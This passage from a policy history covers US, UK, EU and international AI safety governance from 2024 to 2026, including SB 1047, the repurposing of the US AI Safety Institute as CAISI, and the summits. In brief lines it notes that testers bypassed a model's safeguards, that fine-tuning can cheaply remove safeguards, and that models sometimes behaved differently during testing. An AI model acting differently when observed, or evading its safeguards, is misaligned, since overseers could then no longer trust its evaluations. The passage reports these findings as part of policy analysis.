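Another argument against the rules was that even modest delays matter in a close race with China. Andreessen Horowitz said that Chinese companies were catching up fast and that this was the worst time for new burdens. Lofgren and Eshoo thought the United States was still ahead but could easily lose its lead. OpenAI (2024) wanted federal rules, arguing that national security is a federal responsibility and that states would compete with Washington for the few people who understood the risks.

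However, the bill would also have required developers to protect their models against sophisticated hackers, making it harder for China to steal them. The argument about China also fits poorly with the defence of open-source AI, because Chinese companies can download any model that an American company publishes. On federal rules, Wiener answered that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks" (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). OpenAI's letter endorsed a federal bill to give the US testing centre a basis in law, but Congress never passed it.

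### Open-source developers

Lofgren noted that small companies can use advanced models mainly because larger ones publish them. A developer that is liable for what strangers do with its model may stop publishing. She also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that somebody else could switch off. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or share open software, supported the bill's goals but asked for changes to protect open-source developers.

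Legislators dealt with the shutdown problem by limiting SB 1047's shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. According to the campaign site's page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, developers could still publish a covered model after testing it and reasonably judging it safe enough.

But the liability problem is harder to solve. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI said that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens. The Assembly committee calculated that this is about one 65-millionth of the training data. A stranger could therefore remove a published model's safeguards with very little computing power, far below the point at which the bill would have transferred responsibility away from the original developer. The committee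 doubted that the developer could guarantee safety under those conditions.

The final bill required only reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. It would still have discouraged companies from publishing the most dangerous models, which was presumably the intent. Whether this was a flaw depends on how dangerous those models would be.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their own advantage. A guest on an a16z podcast called SB 1047 a "regressive tax on AI innovation", because large companies have lawyers and lobbyists to shape the definitions while start-ups do not. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that if only a few companies have to comply, a regulator will deal mostly with those companies, and they may gradually gain influence over it.

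But no Big Tech company publicly supported the bill and many opposed it, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. This suggests they did not expect it to protect them. The cost threshold also excluded nearly all start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, not to a company's total funding.

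The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that many more would follow. This was the wrong threshold, because it applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Lofgren and Eshoo's worry about influence is harder to dismiss. The AI Now Institute, which favours stricter regulation, makes a similar complaint about the safety institutes, whose testing standards came partly from work with the industry.

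### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

- Regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- The bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model.
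- Any solution had to rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

He rejected two arguments that industry groups had pressed on him. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

His point about small models would justify a broader law, but that would burden the small developers many opponents wanted to protect. His preference for regulating by use works well for a system that screens job applicants, but less well for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, because that person will ignore rules about permitted uses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection on thezvi soon after the veto.

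Newsom also cited the US testing centre's work on guidance as a better, evidence-based approach. But no statute had established the centre, and the presidential election was five weeks away. Wiener complained that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not done so for more than forty years and did not try this time. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on safeguards, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

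The opponents stayed organised. By December Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was saying that he no longer wanted to drive the conversation on AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). But in 2025 his firm helped fund a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leicht had predicted that the opposition would be more effective next time, because its members now knew each other and which attacks worked.

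### Objections to the US testing centre

The testing centre also had critics in Congress. In December 2023, weeks after the centre's launch, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST intended to work with RAND, a think tank with links to the AI industry and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. The members complained that NIST had not announced a competition for the grants and warned that outside groups doing AI safety research often "hide behind secrecy".

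This reasonable complaint about public money concerned how the centre worked, not whether it should exist. In February 2024 some of the same members asked for an additional $10 million for the centre. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) lists three Democrats and three Republicans among the signatories.

In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat, citing two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the centre. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity, and one source said that managers had rushed his hiring. NIST depends on its reputation for neutral measurement, so its scientists had reason to care how outsiders saw the new unit. It is unclear from the report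 how many employees shared these concerns. The Commerce Department still appointed Christiano in April.

### How AI safety gained a party label

The fight over SB 1047 was mostly among Democrats. A Democrat wrote the bill, its best-known critics in Congress were Democrats, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. In national politics, the parties divided over Biden's executive order. Donald Trump promised at a rally in December 2023 to cancel the order on his first day back in office, and in July 2024 the Republican Party put the promise in its election platform.

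The platform called the order "dangerous" and claimed it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. It said Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not specify which parts of the order it meant, but they were probably the instructions on discrimination and civil rights, since many conservatives feared that federal guidance on bias would push companies to build models that suppressed lawful opinions. Some also thought Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act to regulate an industry without asking Congress.

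Neither complaint was about testing models for dangerous capabilities, which members of both parties had just asked Congress to fund. But the order contained both the sections on discrimination and the reporting duties for frontier developers, so a promise to repeal it applied to both.

Leicht argues that advocates should have spent these years building and protecting institutions, and left binding rules until the harms were more tangible. SB 1047 partly supports his argument, since the bill produced lasting opposition and no law. But the US testing centre was an institution and was still drawn into party politics, as he acknowledges. The Republican platform did not mention the centre, but much of the centre's early work came from Biden's order. Trump won the election on 5 November.

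## January to June 2025: the United States withdraws federal backing

Trump kept his promise on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. Trump accused Biden's administration of inflationary, illegal and radical practices, but gave no reason specific to AI.

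Trump repealed more of Biden's order than he needed to, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Most of the order only told agencies to build up their expertise, and Trump could have removed only the contested parts, such as the use of the Defense Production Act. But he had campaigned on repealing all of it, so he may have had little political choice.

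### What the revocation stopped

Three days later, the White House replaced Biden's order with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any measures that obstructed the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures. If an agency could not do so immediately, it had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.

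Some work under Biden's order was already complete, such as a NIST guide to managing the risks of generative AI. In *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, Robusto expected finished projects like this to survive, but thought guidelines, continuing programmes and regulations were more vulnerable. Robusto worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

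The most important loss for AI safety was the unfinished rule on reporting large training runs, which Trump's freeze on new regulations stopped. The freeze also covered a proposed rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their hardware.

If Biden's officials had finished the reporting rule, the slower process of repealing it might have kept it in effect for some months, but not much longer, given the instruction to grant exemptions.

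The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute using powers it already had, as Robusto explains, although many people assumed that Biden's order had created it. Revoking the order removed much of the institute's justification but did not close it. The department would have to decide that separately, and Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had not yet taken office.

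### The planned dismissals

The institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February. She had helped write Biden's order, according to Whitford's *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (2025), so she was an unlikely choice to run the institute under Trump. NIST's director had left at the start of the year. The week after Kelly's departure, the administration left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the Paris summit, where Vice-President JD Vance argued for less regulation.

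A much bigger threat emerged on 19 February, when Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff running the CHIPS Act subsidies. Axios concluded that the institute was "gutted", but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) said that officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss.

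The administration was targeting probationary employees across the government. New federal employees typically spend a year on probation, when they are easier to fire. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. A cut that had nothing to do with AI could therefore have removed most of the government's frontier model testers, but few staff at an older laboratory of the same size.

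There is little sign that anyone designed the cuts to end work on AI safety. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was driving them, and Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 a few months earlier. However, his AI company had not joined the institute's research consortium.

NIST dismissed 73 people on 3 March, about 15 per cent of the number planned. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute probably lost almost no one in the dismissals, since all its employees had technical expertise.

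The status of the 73 then remained unsettled for weeks. A federal judge in Maryland ordered several agencies, including NIST, to reinstate the probationary employees they had fired, as AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) reported. The Commerce Department reinstated its own but put them on leave. In April, after the court order was lifted, the department began firing them again, according to QOSHE's *Commerce refires probationary employees as court order lifts* (2025). A court eventually found the government's mass firings of probationary staff illegal but did not require agencies to rehire many of the workers.

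These dismissals were only a small part of what NIST lost that year. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, used official personnel data to show that the agency shrank by 17 per cent in 2025. More than 700 people left, only about 80 of them through the government's offer of paid leave in exchange for resigning, and the data record no formal layoffs. Because of a hiring freeze, NIST could replace few of them. The figures cover all of NIST and do not show how many people the institute lost, but they suggest that most of the damage came from unfilled departures rather than the mass firings reported in headlines.

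### Who wanted to keep the institute

The institute had supporters in both parties. In December 2024, Republican senator Mike Rounds said NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to give the rest of the government technical help with AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Democratic senator Martin Heinrich said there was relative consensus in the Senate that its role was important. When the cuts threatened NIST in February, Rounds and two other Republican senators, Todd Young and Jerry Moran, pushed back, sources told Axios (2025).

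Companies wanted the institute too. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had asked Congress to give it a statutory basis. After the March dismissals, several technology trade groups raised concerns about the damage to NIST, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported. Some of these companies had fought SB 1047 only months before, but they supported the institute because it was useful to them and could not fine them.

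The most powerful opponent was Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2024 he had blocked a bill by Young that would have established the institute in law, arguing that it would help Biden over-regulate AI. His spokesman told Axios that committee Republicans thought the institute was based on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'".

Cruz's worry had some basis. If a state writes voluntary federal guidance into law, as California had tried to do with SB 1047, companies in practice have to follow it.

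It is hard to be sure whether this support saved the institute, because NIST also spared technical staff who had nothing to do with AI. The fate of another body suggests that usefulness mattered. In March the Department of Homeland Security ended its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board along with seven other advisory councils. The board gave advice but did not test models, so companies lost no service they relied on. The institute, meanwhile, was still testing frontier models for national security risks, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

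The institute's supporters did not secure a statute for it. Young had offered to change the institute's name or edit his bill to meet "the needs or concerns of anyone", but he held off reintroducing the bill until he knew what the White House wanted. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, promised a House bill but had not introduced it by late February. Legal form therefore affected how quickly the Trump administration could act more than how far it could go. Trump ended Biden's order with one signature on his first day in office. His commerce secretary did not announce a new mandate for the institute until June, which gave its supporters more than four months to argue for keeping it.

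### From safety institute to CAISI

In spring 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST gave the institute's outside research partners new instructions (Smith, 2025). NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in what models produced.

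Even so, the institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. Shortly before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that this was the planned name, and that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June, Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd because the institute's standards and tests were all voluntary.

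The table compares that statement with what the government said about the institute in 2023 and 2024. The earlier wording comes from the department's founding announcement, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and a Biden directive on national security.

| Subject | Institute, 2023 and 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
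|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "Beneficial AI depends on AI safety" | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI secure | Replaced |
| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems, plus help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, but narrower |
| Role towards companies | Main federal contact for voluntary testing | Main federal contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
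| Access to models | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering major models before and after release | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, with no mention of timing | Kept |
| Risks to evaluate | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Nothing | Dropped |
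| Foreign models | Nothing specific | Their capabilities, their adoption, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Other governments | A global network of safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and US dominance of AI standards | Replaced |

Much of the interest in foreign models was due to DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January it had released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best, apparently for a small fraction of the usual cost, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day. Brookings cites a security firm's finding that the DeepSeek model was more likely than comparable American ones to produce malicious code and material related to chemical and biological weapons. Testing Chinese models gave the centre a job that Republicans who disliked the word "safety" could easily support.

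### A new label or a new purpose

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same". The institute's record mostly supports this. It had published two model evaluations before Trump took office, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The first also tested Claude's safeguards, which testers bypassed with publicly known techniques. Neither evaluation had a section on discrimination or misinformation, so the narrower mandate removed little from the tests the institute was running.

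The statement could still affect future tests. It did not mention software and AI development. That omission matters to people worried about losing control of AI, because a model that is good at AI research could speed up the development of more powerful ones. "Demonstrable" is also an awkward standard for a risk that nobody expects to see until models improve. But the statement listed its three risks as examples, so the centre could still study others.

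The day after the renaming was announced, Carvao (2025) wrote that it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By July he was more pessimistic, describing it as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" (Carvao, 2025).

His later view best fits the centre's international role. The United States had launched the network of safety institutes in San Francisco only the previous November. A critique in Tech Policy Press argued that CAISI seemed less interested in working with other countries than in making them follow American rules, though it conceded that the old institute had also served American dominance. People who had wanted the institute to help with bias or fake content also had good reason to think that it no longer served its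 original purpose.

Federal work on catastrophic misuse changed mostly in name. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, had partly predicted this after the election. He wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or a cover for censorship, but that a Republican administration could do focused work on major risks in a way that a Democratic one could not.

Later decisions were mixed. The action plan Trump had ordered in January came out in July 2025. According to NIST, the plan gave it work on evaluating AI systems, understanding their inner workings and controlling them. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from its research consortium's name and turned the group towards innovation and adoption, but restarted its work on chemical and biological security.

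Industry groups welcomed the reformed centre. The Information Technology Industry Council praised its continued emphasis on voluntary testing, CIO Dive reported, and urged the administration to work with Congress to give it enough resources. At the time, the White House was proposing to cut NIST's budget. The centre still had no statute, so the commerce secretary could rewrite its mandate again at any time. Disputes over its directors and its reports followed in 2026.

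## 2025 and 2026: Britain, the European Union and the international summits

The Trump administration began pressing other governments to regulate AI less while it was still deciding what to do with its own safety institute. Vice-President JD Vance delivered that message in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order.

### From safety to action in Paris

France had agreed at Bletchley to host a later safety summit, but President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and called his event the AI Action Summit. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from about 30 countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, and France announced investment pledges of more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to manage the risks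 of their frontier models. Many had since published plans for doing so, but none presented them in Paris.

Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He told the other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that too much regulation could kill a new industry. He also attacked two EU laws, saying that the Digital Services Act pushed American companies towards censorship and that the EU's privacy law made life hard for small firms. Neither law is mainly about AI, which suggests that the administration's quarrel with the EU was about American technology companies in general. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke, although she too talked mostly about investment.

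Most governments found the summit's statement easy to sign. It stressed digital divides and the UN's development goals, and listed safety among several qualities that AI should have. Its few practical measures included a platform for public-interest AI and a network to study the effects on jobs. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused.

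The United States gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette noted. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain had nearly the opposite complaint. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address national security.

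Downing Street denied that it was following Trump. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text. The British explanation also fits poorly with Britain's earlier promotion of the Bletchley Declaration, which was vague too. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. That chance was probably at least part of the government's motive. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a junior minister, repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

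A government could also refuse to sign because it wanted more done about safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, had urged countries not to sign because the text was vague. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### Delhi and the American position

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the original purpose. India called it the AI Impact Summit and opened it to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put attendance at about 300,000 and described the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The host government announced voluntary "frontier AI commitments" on sharing data about how people use AI and improving models in neglected languages. The commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate on risks (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration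 on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026).

The United States signed this time, and the Delhi Declaration had the support of 86 countries, including China, and two international organisations when it was released, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The signatories called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational", but everything in the declaration was voluntary.

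Signing required no concessions from the Trump administration, and its position had not softened. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He wanted other countries to buy American technology instead. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new World Bank fund, export financing, technical volunteers from the Peace Corps, and a scheme to combine partner countries' own AI companies with American technology. The administration was unwilling to support even a voluntary assessment of the risks, although Brookings thought, plausibly, that signing might show some openness to voluntary cooperation.

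Two weeks before the summit, Yoshua Bengio's group had published its second International AI Safety Report. The report found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that models sometimes behaved differently during testing. Thirty countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU. The first report, a year earlier, had listed the US Commerce Department among its backers, but this time American officials commented on drafts and declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the findings or wanted to avoid another international commitment. No other government's endorsement mattered as much, because most frontier developers are American.

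Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits and using existing bodies such as the UN instead.

### How the network of institutes lost the word "safety"

The international network of safety institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024, proved more durable than the summits' agenda. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Elizabeth Kelly was its first chair, and the post stayed empty for months after she left the US institute.

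At a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, members elected Oliver Ilott, the director of the UK institute, to replace her. Goo (2025), in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, reports that the American and British delegates also wanted to rename the network to match their own institutes' new names. The Americans proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards", and the British proposed "Security". Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, quotes the head of the South Korean institute as saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear", and notes that the United States took no part in the network's second and third joint testing exercises.

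In December the members settled on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which contains none of the disputed words. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by Britain's technology department, DSIT.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, with the United States still a member, and completed its first guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which builds on work by NIST and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best so that testers do not underestimate it. Technical work like this may have survived because it is uncontroversial and does not oblige a government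 to act on a bad result.

### The UK institute after Sunak

Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and kept his institute. It could have been abolished, since James, Petrovsky and colleagues had found that British ministers tend to abolish bodies their predecessors created. No statute protected the institute, but it had money, a good reputation among other governments and access to unreleased models.

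Its initial £100 million was meant to last two years, but Chatham House, a British foreign affairs think tank, says the big private AI companies spend more than that in a week. Sunak's government had promised steady funding until 2030. In October 2026 a Labour chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £165 million for defences against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in free use of their models for a new laboratory within that programme, which makes the government more dependent on companies whose models the institute tests.

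The institute now has more than 100 technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Its director has changed at least twice since July 2025, when Ilott held the post. Adam Beaumont was interim director by December, and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser, has since taken over.

The mandate narrowed most when ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Rachovitsa argues that the institute now deals only with security, meaning threats from malicious outsiders. She notes that it replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to unequal outcomes.

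She is right about social harms but probably wrong about loss of control. In a letter to Parliament in 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore this. The institute kept working on the subject. On 29 November 2026 it sent the prime minister a four-page letter, which Downing Street published the next day. In the letter, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

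Access to models is the institute's weakest point. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Other countries then asked to learn from the institute's work. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, said Britain would cooperate with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release.

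However, the debate in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took place days after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Replying to the minister, a peer said Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute had kept its budget and staff, but a foreign company or government could still prevent it from doing its main job.

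### Andy Burnham's change of emphasis

Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. Around that time, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not consider AI a priority in itself, even though AI policy experts outside the United States had panicked over the American decision to cut off access to Fable.

Within months Burnham was giving AI much more attention. He gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat in cabinet and set up a taskforce on AI. In September he appointed Jade Leung as its security adviser and as the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung provided continuity, having been the institute's chief technology officer and advised the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI.

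Some of the pressure on Burnham came from inside AI companies. In September he had to answer questions in the House of Commons after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that there was evidence it had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on measures to keep AI under human control.

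### The British AI bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would look for suitable legislation but did not announce a bill. In June 2025 ministers postponed the plan again to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

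Twycross wrote the following month that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". She added that any law had to fit a broader global approach and minimise the burden on businesses. Waiting for a global approach was risky, because the United States opposed one.

In May 2026 an MP asked in the Commons whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough. According to the record on Westminster Brief, the minister answered that existing rules already applied to AI at the point of use, and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots. The answer was close to what officials under Sunak had told MPs in 2023. Regulating at the point of use can deal with a chatbot that harms children, but it gives the government no right to test a frontier model before its release.

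In a speech in October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he put more weight on expertise. He pointed out that early laws to protect children in British factories had achieved little because nobody enforced them, and that this changed in 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors. But Parliament gave those inspectors a legal right to enter factories, and the UK institute has no equivalent right to see a model.

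According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government was divided on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Some ministers apparently wanted legal powers. The same month, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thought the clause gave ministers very broad discretion.

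On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law in a BBC interview. He said that no one country could pass such a law and that it might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). His fear of losing access is reasonable, since Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024 because of European rules. But Britain had trouble with access twice in 2026 even without such a law. After more than two years in office, Labour has expanded the Conservatives' institute but has not passed the law it promised in its manifesto.

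### The European Union's law

Unlike Britain, the European Union chose to legislate. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and designed it mainly around how people use AI. The draft banned a few uses and set conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The European Parliament later wanted to add duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other products on.

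In November 2023, shortly after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy objected to those duties. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. The French and German governments worried that binding rules would hold back Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Developers have to document all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Its developer then has to test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. France and Germany weakened the requirements, as Chatham House says, but the duties are still binding, and the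 Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but most of its rules were due to apply later, which gave opponents time to organise. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the main rules for two years. According to Chatham House, technology companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

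The EU first retreated in February 2025, when the Commission said it would drop planned rules, separate from the AI Act, to make it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI. It could do this alone because the rules were not yet law. The AI Act was harder to change because amendments needed approval from both the Parliament and the national governments. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments provisionally agreed on new dates in May 2026.

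| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Most high-risk uses, such as in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
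| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had a practical argument for the delay, since the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The delay postponed protections against discrimination in hiring and credit by 16 months. It did not change the dates for the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk.

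Those duties rely partly on a code of practice, which explains how developers can comply. Most large AI companies have agreed to follow it, though Meta refused. As Chatham House says, the code is non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure, but a company that rejects it still has to obey the Act. Enforcement is a more serious weakness, because the Commission needs enough skilled staff to judge a company's tests and enough political confidence to fine an American company.

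### Pressure, rivalry and demands for access

Governments outside the United States have resisted or weakened AI safety measures for different reasons, and American pressure explains only part of this. In Paris, Vance said the administration was troubled that some governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium at the time, so other governments had reason to take the warning seriously.

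It is hard to show that such pressure changed a particular decision. Within days of the speech, the Commission announced that it would drop the liability rules, but Henna Virkkunen, its head of digital policy, told the Financial Times that the aim was to cut red tape, not to please Vance, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*. Officials had probably made the decision before he spoke. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash as one cause of the EU's shift, alongside pressure from industry and worries about growth.

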